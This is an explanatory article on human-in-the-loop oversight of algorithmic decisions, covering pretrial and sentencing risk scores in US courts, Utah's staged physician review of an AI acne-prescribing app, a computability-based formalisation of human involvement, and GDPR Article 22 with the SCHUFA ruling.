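# Human-in-the-loop oversight of AI decisions, with judicial risk scores as the main example

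## How a risk score reaches a judge

In human-in-the-loop oversight, a person takes part in a particular decision that an automated system has informed, and can change that decision before it takes effect. Hospitals, public agencies and courts use versions of it, mostly where the stakes are high and few people would accept a machine's answer as final. One of the best-documented cases is in US criminal courts, where a judge setting bail or passing sentence often has a risk score in the file. The score is a number or category that estimates how likely the defendant is to miss a court date or commit another offense. Researchers can compare these estimates with what defendants later did, which is partly why *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) uses risk scores as the test case for its review of research on AI and judging.

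The score comes from a risk assessment instrument, a fixed procedure that turns facts about a defendant into an estimate of future misconduct. Several people handle the case before it reaches the judge, and their choices affect the score the judge reads.

### From the jail to the bench

Suppose police in Virginia arrest a 23-year-old man for a nonviolent felony. Riley (2024) describes what happens next in *Overriding (In)justice*, for which she interviewed 74 people who work in or around pretrial services and visited eight jurisdictions. Before his first hearing, he is seen in jail by a pretrial officer from a local agency that interviews and supervises people awaiting trial. The officer asks about his job and drug use, looks up his criminal record and fills in the state's form. Each answer carries points, which add up to a risk score. Cutoff scores separate one risk level from the next.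 A chart called the Praxis combines his risk level with the type of charge to produce a recommendation to release or detain him. The officer's report goes to the judge, the prosecutor and the defense lawyer, and the judge decides whether to release him.

Some of the facts on the form depend on which officer fills it in. One officer told Riley that a defendant who works 20 hours a week counts as employed, whether or not he pays tax on the wages. A colleague in the same agency set the threshold at 30 hours and did not count odd jobs. The state manual lists past drug treatment as a possible sign of a history of drug abuse without specifying how recent it must be, so one officer looks for convictions, counseling and failed tests while another relies on conversation. A third officer admitted to changing the employment and drug answers in borderline cases to see whether the recommendation changed,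 and to keeping the changes that seemed legitimate.

Sometimes the judge gets no score because the defendant was never interviewed. The interview needs the cooperation of jail staff, and pretrial officers suspected that some guards reported refusals just to avoid fetching the defendant. A public defender told Riley that courts hold a note of non-cooperation against the client, although it has no bearing on whether he will come back to court.

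Virginia's officers may also override the recommendation, that is, depart from it openly, with a written reason and in no more than 15 percent of cases. Some do so because they think an addict is safer in jail than at home, though the instrument measures no such danger. Others fear blame. One officer said that in rape cases the answer was always no bond, whatever the instrument recommended, and preferred to "let the judge override me." That officer's caution depends on there being a second human further along. A judge who read the recommendation as a professional's honest estimate of risk would be misreading it. (The Virginia General Assembly's *Chapter 526* (2026) has since amended the officers' statutory duties on assessments, so some details may differ today.)

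Kentucky gives its officers less discretion over scoring. State-run call centers compute the scores, using an instrument that requires no interview. But officers still write reports on each defendant's finances, past conduct and drug history, and Riley found that these reports give them plenty of room to steer a judge toward or away from release. Tighter control over the score had moved some of their discretion from scoring to the reports that follow.

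### Three instruments

COMPAS is a commercial product of the company Northpointe, now called Equivant. Its report to a sentencing judge shows three bars, for pretrial, general and violent recidivism (a return to offending), each on a scale of one to ten. Northpointe's *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* (2012) gives the form of the violence score:

violent risk = − (w₁ × age) − (w₂ × age at first arrest) + (w₃ × history of violence) + (w₄ × vocational and educational problems) + (w₅ × history of noncompliance)

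Each w is a weight that reflects how strongly the item was associated with later offenses against people in Northpointe's data. Because of the two minus signs, defendants score lower if they are older or were first arrested later in life, and the effect can be large. The guide describes a hypothetical man of 51, first arrested at 33, whose record includes three arrests for assault or domestic violence, one for a violent property offense and one for a weapons offense. He has no education or work problems and no history of breaking supervision, and he scores a 3. If he were 25 and first arrested at 16, he would score an 8. The violence score leaves out the current offense because Northpointe found that it did not help predict general violent recidivism.

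Northpointe keeps the sizes of the weights in COMPAS secret. In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered Loomis's objection to the use of COMPAS at his sentencing. The report in the file listed 21 questions with their answers. Loomis could check whether he really had 12 earlier arrests, but he couldn't find out how much they had added to his score.

The one-to-ten score is a decile, a rank within a comparison group that Northpointe calls the norm group. A 1 means that the raw total falls in the lowest tenth of that group, and a 10 means that it falls in the highest. Deciles 1 to 4 count as low risk, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high. About three in ten members of the norm group are therefore labelled high risk, however many of them go on to offend. The agency using the software chooses from eight norm groups, which are divided by sex and by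 whether people are in prison, in jail or on probation. Northpointe warns that a low decile within a very violent norm group need not mean a low risk of violence. Wisconsin's corrections department used one composite group both for people in its institutions and for people under supervision in the community until the draft report *Comparison of CORE Norm Groups*, which was written to pick a better match.

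The Public Safety Assessment, or PSA, is an instrument for bail decisions, and its scoring rules are public. The philanthropy Arnold Ventures created it in 2013 from 1.5 million case records, of which, according to Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research, the initiative that supports its users, only about half were usable. In the rest the defendant had stayed in jail or the data were incomplete. The PSA uses nine factors, all of them about age, the current charge and the person's record, and neither race nor gender is among them. Different selections from the nine feed three separate scores, as Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *How the PSA Works* sets out:

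| Predicted outcome | Factors that count | Form of the result |
|---|---|---|
| Failure to appear in court | Pending charge; any prior conviction; missed court dates in the past two years; older missed court dates | 1 to 6 |
| New arrest | Age; pending charge; prior misdemeanor, felony and violent convictions; missed court dates in the past two years; prior sentence to incarceration | 1 to 6 |
| New violent arrest | Current violent offense; the same at age 20 or younger; pending charge; any prior conviction; prior violent conviction | Flag or no flag |

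Scoring still requires interpretation. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Responsible Use of the Public Safety Assessment* (2022) requires scorers to use only the official definitions, yet a pretrial manager told Riley that counties in her state interpret the same factors differently. "Violent" is a broad category that does not correspond exactly to local criminal codes, so a person or office has to decide which crimes count as violent.

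Local officials write a separate rule that turns the PSA's scores into a recommendation. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) analyzes a randomized trial of the PSA in Dane County, Wisconsin. There, a fixed formula called the decision-making framework combined the three scores with other information, such as the county's resources, and recommended either cash bail, where the defendant must deposit money to get out, or a signature bond, which requires no deposit. Two people with identical scores can thus receive different recommendations in different counties, and a judge who rejects a recommendation may accept the prediction and disagree only with the local policy that converts it into an action.

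Virginia's Nonviolent Risk Assessment is used after conviction and is separate from the bail instrument that scored the invented defendant. When the state abolished parole in 1994, legislators wanted to free prison space for violent offenders, so they told the state's new sentencing commission to look for a way to give 25 percent of the lowest-risk drug and property offenders bound for incarceration some other sanction. *Assessing Risk* (2019), an article on how Virginia's judges use the resulting worksheet, lists its five items for larceny: age, gender, prior adult felony convictions, prior adult incarcerations, and whether the person was already on probation or under some other legal restraint. A total below the cutoff leads to a recommendation for an alternative such as probation, treatment or a shorter stay in a local jail. The prison term in the ordinary sentencing guidelines stands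 if the total is above the cutoff.

The Virginia Criminal Sentencing Commission's *2025 Annual Report* (2025) counts 4,225 eligible offenders with a completed form in fiscal year 2025, and the instrument recommended an alternative for 49 percent of them. The form is never used on people with a violent felony record or a mandatory minimum sentence. Judges do not have to follow the recommendation, and the commission still counts a judge who gives a recommended offender the ordinary guidelines term as in agreement with the guidelines.

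Hardly any of these instruments use modern machine learning, although people often call them artificial intelligence. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found that most use classical statistics. The PSA's points appear to come from logistic regression, a decades-old method for estimating how much each factor raises the odds of an outcome, with the results rounded to whole numbers so that a clerk can add them up. Outside researchers who tried to reconstruct COMPAS arrived at something close to a weighted sum. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi could identify only one deployed machine-learning tool, at Pennsylvania's parole board. It used a random forest, a method that combines the predictions of many decision trees. The evidence on whether machine learning would predict crime better is mixed. It works best with rich data such as images or text, and a defendant's file reduces to a handful of entries like age and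 prior arrests.

### Cutoffs and errors

Any tool that sorts people will put some of them in the wrong group. Suppose a court handles 1,000 defendants, of whom 300 would reoffend if released, and a tool flags 350 as high risk. Of those 350, 170 would reoffend and 180, the false positives, would not. The tool also misses 130 people who would reoffend, the false negatives. It classifies 690 people correctly, the 170 it rightly flagged and the 520 it rightly left unflagged. Its accuracy is therefore 69 percent, slightly below the 70 percent that a tool would achieve by flagging nobody.

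The rows below show what happens when the court moves the cutoff but the scores stay the same. The middle row is the example just given, and all three rows are invented.

| Cutoff | People flagged | Would reoffend | False positives | False negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 150 | 90 | 60 | 210 |
| Middle | 350 | 170 | 180 | 130 |
| Low | 550 | 230 | 320 | 70 |

Moving from the middle cutoff to the low one flags 60 more people who would reoffend and 140 more who would not. Whether that is justified depends on how one weighs detaining a harmless person against releasing a dangerous one. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi rightly call this a normative choice, which no amount of data can settle. In Virginia, the commission set the cutoff for nonviolent offenders to meet a policy target of diverting a quarter of them if judges always complied. Under the state's separate instrument for sex offenders,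 a single point can greatly change the recommended sentence. A score of 27 leaves the guidelines unchanged, but at 28 they always recommend prison, and the top of the recommended range rises by 50 percent. The increase is 100 percent at 34 points and 300 percent at 44.

The terms "false positive" and "false negative" also apply to a judge's decisions. Ben-Michael and colleagues define a false positive as cash bail for someone who would not have committed a new crime on a signature bond, and a false negative as a signature bond followed by a new crime. But a court that keeps a defendant in jail never learns whether that person would have committed a new crime if released.

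Because error counts depend on the cutoff, researchers usually report the area under the curve (AUC), which does not. The AUC is the chance that the tool gives a randomly chosen person who would reoffend a higher score than a randomly chosen person who would not, with ties counted as half. A coin toss gets 0.5 and a perfect tool gets 1. The invented court has 300 people in one group and 700 in the other, which makes 210,000 pairs. If the tool separates people only at the three cutoffs in the table, it ranks the equivalent of 147,000 pairs correctly, for an AUC of 0.70.

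Real instruments perform at about that level. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report figures from three earlier reviews. Across six pretrial instruments, including the PSA and COMPAS, AUCs ranged from 0.64 to 0.73. For nine sentencing instruments the range was 0.42 to 0.82, but it narrowed to between 0.57 and 0.75 in studies of more than 500 people, so the extremes came from smaller studies. An older review of 68 studies in thirteen countries found an average AUC of 0.66 for offending in general, 0.72 for violent offending and 0.74 for sexual offending. Northpointe's guide describes AUCs from 0.70 to 0.75 as moderate to strong, though a tool with an AUC of 0.70 still ranks three pairs in ten the wrong way round.

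A judge deciding about one defendant also needs to know how often people with the same label reoffend. An AUC does not show this, because it depends only on the order of the scores. New York's Division of Criminal Justice Services (DCJS) checked these rates for COMPAS among people on probation. Police rearrested 16.9 percent of the low-risk group, 32.7 percent of the medium-risk group and 53.8 percent of the high-risk group. The categories are informative, but nearly half of the high-risk group had no new arrest. Few validation studies test whether predicted probabilities match observed rates in this way.

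### Bail and sentencing

How much a prediction should count depends on the judge's decision. A bail hearing takes place before conviction, and its purpose is not punishment. The judge mainly considers what the defendant will do before trial, and weighs the risk of a missed court date or a new crime against the drawbacks of jail. The PSA's three scores bear directly on that question. The judge's decision does not always determine who is released, however. In Dane County, some defendants pay their cash bail and leave, while others with a signature bond stay in jail because immigration officials or another authority have asked for a hold.

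In Loomis, the Wisconsin Supreme Court listed four purposes of sentencing: deterrence, rehabilitation, retribution and segregation, meaning the removal of the offender from society. Risk scores are relevant to segregation and can help with rehabilitation, but they have no bearing on retribution, which depends on what the offender deserves for the crime. The usual compromise, which *Assessing Risk* traces to the legal scholar Norval Morris, is to base a ceiling on the punishment on what the offender deserves and to allow considerations such as risk below it. Virginia's tool for nonviolent offenders fits this compromise because it can only move a recommendation away from prison. The sex-offender tool is harder to reconcile with it because a high score raises the ceiling itself.

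Because of this difference, a judge's disagreement with a score can mean different things at sentencing and at bail. A judge who sends a low-risk thief to prison may fully accept the prediction but believe that the theft deserves prison. If so, the thief's later good behavior would not show that the judge was wrong. At bail, judges who depart from the recommendation more often do so because they predict a different outcome or have a different tolerance for risk. If the defendant goes free, later events can at least partly test the prediction.

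## What it means to be in the loop, and the arrangements that share the name

Several people shape a risk score before a judge reads it, and a definition of the human in the loop has to settle which of them it covers. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, apply the term to a person who takes part in one particular decision reached with the help of an algorithm. Their examples include a doctor who chooses whether to consult a diagnostic program about one patient, a pilot who shares the flying with an autopilot, and a military commander who declines to attack a target that an algorithm recommended. The contrasting case is a company whose software scans résumés and video interviews and rejects applicants without anyone looking at the results. (In machine learning, "human in the loop" also names the people who label training data, which is a different matter because nobody's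 individual case depends on their answers.)

Three tests help in applying the definition: timing (does the person act before the decision takes effect?), power (can the person change the decision?) and examination (does the person examine the case?).

Crootof and colleagues include timing and power in their definition, which covers anyone who can change, approve or immediately implement an individual decision. They deliberately don't require the person to examine the decision, so an official who approves everything unread is still in the loop. They wanted to study laws that put people in that position without making sure they could do the job. Kiel Brennan-Marquez, Karen Levy and Daniel Susser, whom they cite, are stricter and require the person to have some meaningful influence. Both Crootof and Kaminski had taken a similar position in earlier work.

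Part of this disagreement arises because people use the definition for different purposes. A scholar surveying where the law has placed people needs the wide definition, because the strict one would exclude the failures. A defendant who wants to know whether anybody considered his case needs the strict definition, and legal tests of human involvement often depend on the same question. It therefore helps to keep the tests separate, since a person can meet the timing and power tests for being in the loop without doing the work that most people assume the role involves.

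### Hard cases

A judge might follow every recommendation for a year and still meet the tests of timing and power, because she signs the orders before they take effect and could refuse to sign any of them. It is harder to tell whether she examines the cases. If a judge who read the files would disagree with one recommendation in ten, she would agree with fifty in a row only about once in 200 such runs, so a long unbroken record is a reason for suspicion. It is not proof, because she may read every file and believe that the county's policy should be followed unless something unusual turns up, and nothing unusual may have turned up. The key question is whether she would have decided differently on different facts, and the court record doesn't show that.

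A judge who reaches a view before reading the score easily passes all three tests, but the algorithm's part in the decision is in doubt. If the score never changes the judge's mind, the decision is an ordinary human one with a score added to the file. If it sometimes does, the score works as a second opinion, after the judge has formed a first one without it. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) mentions a proposal by Natarajan and colleagues to call arrangements like this "AI-in-the-loop", where the software is one component of a process that people run.

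The pretrial officer who fills in the questionnaire is harder to classify. In Virginia, the officer interviews the defendant in jail before the decision and may examine the defendant more closely than anyone else will. But the officer has no authority to release or detain anybody and can only influence what the judge reads.

Whether this officer is in the loop depends on the decision. Crootof and colleagues use the example of an elevator. If its task is to move between floors on request, the elevator is fully automatic and elevator operators are no longer in the loop. If the task includes choosing the floor, the passenger is in the loop and makes most of the decisions. Similarly, the Virginia officer is in the loop when deciding what to recommend, and can even override the instrument. For the decision about release, the officer is closer to a source of information. A government's promise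 of "a human in the loop" is therefore vague unless it names the decision.

An appeal court can change the result and may study the case more thoroughly than the trial judge did. But it usually acts too late to be in the loop, because the defendant has been in jail, or out of it, since the first order. If the order is on hold until the appeal ends, the appeal judges are in the loop. Crootof and colleagues write that a system is arguably human-in-the-loop if a person reviews the automated decision immediately, before anyone carries it out. Appeal courts also see only the cases that somebody brings, and a defendant who spends two weeks in jail on a mistaken score and then goes home has little reason to appeal.

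Designers are not in the loop on the definition above, because they never see individual cases, though they probably have more influence over the pattern of results than any single judge. Virginia's sentencing commission chose a cutoff that has affected thousands of offenders whose cases its members never saw. Crootof and colleagues adopt this definition because lawmakers tend to think in these terms, but they consider it seriously defective because it hides most of the people who matter. With a self-driving car, for example, engineers choose how much risk the software tolerates, insurers decide whether it is safer than a driver, employers order their truckers to use it, and city officials lay out the streets. A legislature that regulates only the person in the driver's seat leaves all the others unregulated.

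Their criticism is persuasive as advice to legislators but would be less useful as a reason to widen the term. Every machine has designers, so if designers counted, every automated decision would have a human in the loop.

### In, on, over and out of the loop

Engineers were grading the division of work between people and machines long before courts had risk scores. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank drew up the best-known early scale in 1978 for remotely operated undersea vehicles. It has ten levels. At the lowest, the person does everything. Around the middle, the computer proposes an action and carries it out if the person approves. One level higher, the computer acts unless the person vetoes the action within a limited time, and at the highest it acts without regard to the person. Carmakers use a six-level scale from the Society of Automotive Engineers. As Crootof and colleagues point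 out, that scale grades what a vehicle can do and doesn't specify who is actually involved on a given trip. A car at the top level needs no driver, but its owner may still be able to take the wheel and have legal reasons to do so.

The "loop" terms differ in what the person does. A human on the loop watches a system that acts by itself and can step in. When humans are out of the loop (some writers say "off"), nobody takes part in the individual decision. Some writers use "over the loop" as a synonym for "on the loop", while others mean a person who sets the system's rules and decides where it may run. Chiodo and colleagues call that last arrangement human-in-command. This second sense of "over the loop" is more useful because it describes the position of Virginia's sentencing commission.

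Two other common arrangements are also often called "human in the loop." In exception review, a person sees only the cases that a rule selects, and the rest go through automatically. In sampling review, a person checks a share of the decisions, usually after they have taken effect.

We can compare them using the same invented court with 1,000 defendants. Its tool flags 350 people as high risk, 180 of them wrongly, and misses 130 others who would reoffend. Suppose the court detains everyone the tool flags and releases everyone else, unless a person intervenes. The exception rule here sends only the proposed detentions to a judge.

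| Arrangement | When the person acts | Cases seen | Errors within reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the loop, every case | Before the decision takes effect | 1,000 | 180 false positives, 130 false negatives |
| In the loop, exceptions only | Before it takes effect | 350 | 180 false positives, no false negatives |
| On the loop | While the system acts | As many as the person can watch | Whatever the person notices in time |
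| Review of every case afterwards | After it takes effect | 1,000 | All 310, once jail or release has begun |
| Review of a 10 percent sample | After it takes effect | 100 | About 31, once jail or release has begun |
| Over the loop | When setting or revising the rules | None individually | Patterns, such as a high overall error rate |
| Out of the loop | Never | None | None |

The figures in the last column are upper limits, because they assume a reviewer who recognizes every error they see. Real judges are much less accurate. The figures still show that the choice of arrangement determines which errors a person has a chance to correct.

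Exception review saves a great deal of time, and its value depends on the rule that picks the exceptions. The court above would make no attempt to catch false negatives. That policy may be defensible, but officials should adopt it knowingly. Another rule sends a person the cases in which the software's confidence estimate is low. This helps with low-confidence errors, but reviewers will not see the cases in which the software is wrong with high confidence.

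The main difficulty for a person on the loop is having enough time to intervene. Crootof and colleagues cite sixteen cases, found by US safety regulators, in which Tesla's Autopilot gave up control of the car less than one second before a crash. The driver was free to steer but realistically had no time to do so. This problem is common in supervision and gets worse as systems get faster. A high-frequency trading firm that waited for a person to approve each order would lose the advantage it had bought the software for.

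The distinction between "in" and "on" the loop is also less firm than the words suggest. Crootof and colleagues place many supervisors in the loop, reasoning that someone who can intervene in an individual decision takes part in it. On that view, a guard watching a screen and a judge with a file belong in the same category. It seems better to keep the terms separate, because the system carries on if the guard does nothing, whereas there is no order until the judge acts.

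The value of a review after the event depends on how much can still be undone. A reviewer who finds that a welfare payment was wrongly refused can order it paid, but no reviewer can give a defendant back a week spent in jail, and the defendant may have lost a job in that time. A late reviewer may have the advantage of knowing how things turned out, though in a bail case this is true only for defendants who were released.

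A person over the loop cannot correct a mistake in an individual defendant's case but is well placed to notice patterns that single-case reviewers miss. An official with the year's figures can see that half of the defendants labeled high-risk never reoffend, which a judge who sees one label at a time cannot tell. The official can then move the cutoff.

### Utah's prescribing pilot

A medical experiment in Utah passes through several of these arrangements in order. On October 5, 2026, the state approved a pilot in which an app from Nolla Health writes first-time prescriptions for acne. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes three stages of physician review. Prescribing normally requires a license, but the *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, 2026), made with the company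 and the state's licensing division, relaxes that requirement for twelve months. The agreement expressly grants regulatory relief without endorsing the product, and it makes the company fully responsible for monitoring the app.

A patient, who must be an adult, answers a medical questionnaire and scans their face from five angles. The software scores the acne from clear to severe, weighs that score against the patient's health details, and selects a treatment. It can choose among only eight medicines, all applied to the skin, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026). The software then sends the prescription to a pharmacy.

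ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) quotes the company's description of the stages:

- For the first 100 patients, two physicians independently review every prescription and must approve it before it reaches the patient. This stage lasts at least four weeks.
- Up to the 500th patient, the app issues prescriptions directly, and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly. This stage lasts at least eight weeks.
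- From then on, a physician reviews a 10 percent sample each month, along with every case that involved a side effect or a referral to a doctor.

Reports differ about the timing. Radio station KDXU's *Utah First to Launch Acne A.I. Prescriptions* describes daily reviews in the middle stage and a weekly sample at the end. The monthly figure is more likely to be right, since it comes from the company's announcement and HealthDay also reports it.

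In the first stage the physicians are in the loop. They act in time, they can refuse, and reviewing the case is their whole task. Once the app issues prescriptions directly, they still see every patient's record but no longer act in time. A patient might use the wrong cream for a week before anyone noticed. That delay is tolerable with acne creams. The company's chief executive, Luis Wenus, argues that the likely side effects are redness, dryness or peeling, and some of these drugs are already sold without a prescription. Reviewing prescriptions after they are issued would be reckless for a drug that can do serious harm in a single dose, and a similar delay would make little sense for bail.

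Exception review runs alongside all three stages. According to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026), a law firm's summary of the signed agreement, certain cases go to a physician before any prescription. KDXU reports that the app also refers patients when its confidence is too low to make a recommendation. Patients can trigger a review themselves by messaging a physician. Zaid Fadul, the company's chief medical adviser, says in KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* that patients who are not improving at their weekly check-ins move to a clinician. Even in the last stage, then, some patients have a human in the loop, though most do not.

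The state is over the loop. Its AI office receives monthly reports on patient numbers and outcomes, and the company cannot move to the next stage without the office's written approval. The company must also show at least 95 percent agreement between the app and the reviewing physicians, with no serious adverse events. Holland & Knight also list the condition that the app must not miss a single "hard stop", a patient who does not qualify for the drug and should be passed to a physician at once. That condition is well chosen because, after the first stage, a doctor reviews a case before it reaches the pharmacy only if the app recognizes it as an exception.

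The other two thresholds are weaker evidence than they may appear. Agreement of 95 percent allows five disagreements among 100 patients. The physicians review cases independently of each other, but they see the app's prescription when they decide whether they agree, so a reviewer who would have chosen a different cream may well let a reasonable one pass. On safety, 100 patients without a serious event is statistically compatible with a true rate of up to about 3 percent, and 500 with a rate of up to about 0.6 percent. The company had also tested the app on more than 10,000 cases beforehand, according to Fadul, who still called the first hundred live patients critically important.

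Sampling can miss rare errors. Suppose the app writes 200 prescriptions a month in the final stage, so a physician checks 20 of them at random. If one prescription in ten is unsuitable, the first month's sample has an 88 percent chance of including at least one bad case. If the rate is one in a hundred, the chance is only 18 percent in a given month, though it rises to 91 percent over a year. Sampling can reveal a general problem with the system, but it does almost nothing for the individual patient, whose bad prescription has a nine in ten chance of going unread. This is presumably why the plan adds a review of every side effect, which catches some of the rare errors once they have harmed a patient.

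Throughout the pilot, each prescription carries a clinician's name, even when, as Wenus acknowledged, no person wrote it. Holland & Knight report that the record also marks the prescription as AI-initiated, next to the overseeing prescriber's identification number. Without that mark, a pharmacist would naturally assume from the name that a doctor had looked at the patient.

Utah used this pattern in an earlier pilot, in which software from the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions for 192 drugs. Physicians were to review the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. The state's medical licensing board protested that nobody had consulted it and that the program put residents at risk. The state kept the program and removed two drugs from the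 list. Nolla met with the board before Nolla was approved, and a physician the board chose now oversees the prescription reviews.

In both pilots, the human in the loop is there partly to measure how well the software performs. Physicians check everything at the start, and if their verdicts show that the software is doing well, the company is entitled to fewer checks. American courts have nothing like this for risk scores. A judge's role in bail does not shrink as the predictions prove accurate, because people want a judge there for reasons besides catching errors.

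### A formal version

The everyday vocabulary groups together people with very different amounts of influence. Chiodo and colleagues try to distinguish them more precisely with ideas from computability theory, the branch of mathematics that studies what machines can compute. They start with the oracle machine, an ordinary computing procedure that can pause at certain points, write a question on a special tape, and have the question replaced at once by an answer from an outside source. This source, called the oracle, can be anything that answers each question.

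The procedure T and the oracle f, a function that gives each question w an answer f(w), together form a complete machine, written Tᶠ. In the paper's interpretation, the system's design fixes T and the human supplies f. The human may also write an emergency stop on the tape, which halts the machine with no output. Unrequested interventions also count as queries, because what prompted the human input makes no difference to the computation.

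Everything then depends on the paper's definition of a real query. A query is real if the computation can branch at that point and the machine could still produce more than one output afterwards. The second condition excludes programs that take different steps depending on the person's answer but reach the same result regardless. The emergency stop does not count as one of the possible outputs.

This yields three kinds of setup, beyond the one in which no human can intervene at all:

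| Setup | Real queries | Mathematical counterpart | Planning a car journey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial monitoring | None; the person can only stop the machine | A total function, which gives one fixed output for each input | The app shows one route, and the driver takes it or ignores it |
| Endpoint action | Exactly one, and the answer is the output | A many-one reduction, which turns the whole problem into one question | The app shows the fastest route, the most fuel-efficient and others, and the driver picks |
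| Involved interaction | More than one, with no limit set in advance | A Turing reduction, which may use many questions, each depending on earlier answers | The driver wants to visit a sibling; the app asks when, with whom and with what luggage, and may end by suggesting the train |

The most useful distinction here is between stopping a system and steering it. If the two physicians in the first stage in Utah may only approve or refuse the app's prescription, they are doing trivial monitoring, the same class as the driver who ignores the suggested route, however carefully they study the patient's face. If they may write a different prescription, they perform an endpoint action. The phrase "a physician reviews every prescription" covers both roles, but only the second lets the physicians prescribe a different cream to a patient who needs one. "Trivial" is an unfortunate word for the weaker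 role, because stopping a harmful prescription may be all that safety requires. Chiodo and colleagues concede in a note that this kind of gatekeeping can be crucial.

The line between vetoing a decision and making it is harder to draw at a bail hearing. An emergency stop leaves a machine with no output, but a defendant is always either in jail or out of it. Because there are only two possible results, a judge who vetoes a recommendation to detain has in effect chosen release. A judge with only a veto may therefore have as much control as one who writes the order from scratch. Whether this is true in other settings depends on what happens by default after a refusal.

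Chiodo and colleagues favor involved interaction because allowing many queries enlarges the set of problems the machine and the person can solve between them. This reverses the usual ranking in computer science, where a many-one reduction is usually regarded as stronger than a Turing reduction because it is a more demanding relation between two problems. Computer scientists normally hold the problem fixed and ask which oracles would solve it. In human oversight the oracle is fixed, because it is whoever has the job, and the question is how many problems that person can help solve. Many queries also give the person more occasions to bring in values and to notice a mistake before the end, and they force the system to produce intermediate steps that a human can read.

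Involved interaction makes the result harder to predict in advance and to explain afterwards, because each real query adds branches to the computation. The paper connects this with a conflict between explaining a decision and assigning responsibility for it. Its case for involved interaction also concerns what such setups could achieve. More human input means more human error as well as more insight, and the paper cites research by Sele and Chugunova suggesting that a human in the loop may lower accuracy even as it makes people readier to use the system.

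Virginia's bail procedure exposes a gap in the classification. The officer's answers on the form and the judge's final decision all count as queries, so the process is more than an endpoint action and formally resembles a Turing reduction. But the form fixes the number of questions in advance, while the paper describes involved interaction as an open-ended exchange. The officer and the judge also contribute only once each, and neither can respond to what the other made of the score. Counting queries shows how often people can affect a result, but not whether anyone involved can reconsider.

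The formal model also omits the test of examination. Any rule that turns questions into answers can serve as f, including "copy the recommendation". A judge who always follows that rule still receives real queries, because a different answer would have led to a different order. The model describes power and timing more precisely, but it does not distinguish attentive judges from inattentive ones.

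When Utah's physicians review a prescription after the app has issued it, the computation that produced it has already finished, so the app ran without a human for that patient. But if the whole pilot counts as the computation, the same review can be a real query, because enough disagreement would push the app below 95 percent and keep it from the next stage. The physicians are then in the loop for deciding how many prescriptions get checked, though not for issuing any one of them.

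## Where an assisted decision ends and an automated one begins

Under the broad definition, an official who approves every case unread is still in the loop. Data protection laws usually take a stricter view. They give people extra rights against solely automated decisions, and an organization could easily avoid those rights if a signature were enough to count as human involvement.

### Article 22 and the token human

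The most influential rule is Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organization may still fully automate such a decision if that is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorizes it and supplies safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. When it relies on contract or consent, the organization must at least offer human intervention, a chance for the person to give their view, and a way to contest the result. Although the article is worded as a right, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) interpreted it in the SCHUFA case, *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), as a ban that applies whether or not anyone invokes it.

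Under guidelines that European regulators finalized in 2018, a decision can count as "solely" automated even if a human takes part. An organization cannot escape Article 22 by inventing a human role, and an employee who routinely applies the computer's output without any real influence on the result does not count as human involvement. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data.

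Dutch judges have applied the idea to Uber. According to *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover*, on the news site netzpolitik.org, Uber deactivated four drivers' accounts after its systems flagged suspected fraud, and the drivers challenged the deactivations. Uber replied that its staff had reviewed the flags, but in 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal was not persuaded that this review had been much more than symbolic.

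If an organization's reviewers do pass the test, Article 22 no longer applies, and the people affected lose its specific rights to contest the result. LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report on automated decisions in the UK public sector, points out that other laws often require human review and transparency anyway. The all-or-nothing structure is still crude. Chiodo and colleagues object that Article 22 takes little account of how differently humans can be involved, so it may treat a reviewer who can only veto the same as one who works through the case with the software.

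### The SCHUFA judgment

SCHUFA is a German company that sells credit scores to lenders. After receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a lender refused a loan to a woman the court papers call OQ. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and demanded that it erase some entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. The data protection authority of the state of Hesse declined to intervene, and OQ went to court. The administrative court in Wiesbaden then asked the CJEU whether producing the score was itself an automated decision.

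The CJEU found that Article 22 has three conditions, all of which must be met:

1. There must be a decision. The GDPR does not define the word, and its preamble says that a decision "may include a measure". The judges concluded that the term is broad enough to cover the result of a calculation about someone's ability to pay.
2. The decision must rest solely on automated processing. Nobody disputed this, since SCHUFA's software produced the score by profiling, the GDPR's term for automated processing that evaluates or predicts things about a person.
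3. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects. Here the judges looked at what lenders did with the score. On the Wiesbaden court's findings, a bank that received an insufficient score refused the loan "in almost all cases".

A score therefore counts as a decision in its own right if a lender "draws strongly" on it. The judges reasoned that treating the score as merely a preparatory step would leave a gap in the article's protection when one company produces the score and another uses it. SCHUFA would not have to explain the score's logic to OQ because it had decided nothing, and the bank could not explain it because it generally did not know how the score worked.

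The ruling meant that SCHUFA's credit scoring was lawful only under one of the three exceptions. The obvious candidate was a German statute on scoring, but the Wiesbaden court seriously doubted that the statute qualified, because it regulated the use of scores and not their production. Any national law that authorizes such scoring must also provide for sound statistical methods, the correction of errors, and a right to human intervention.

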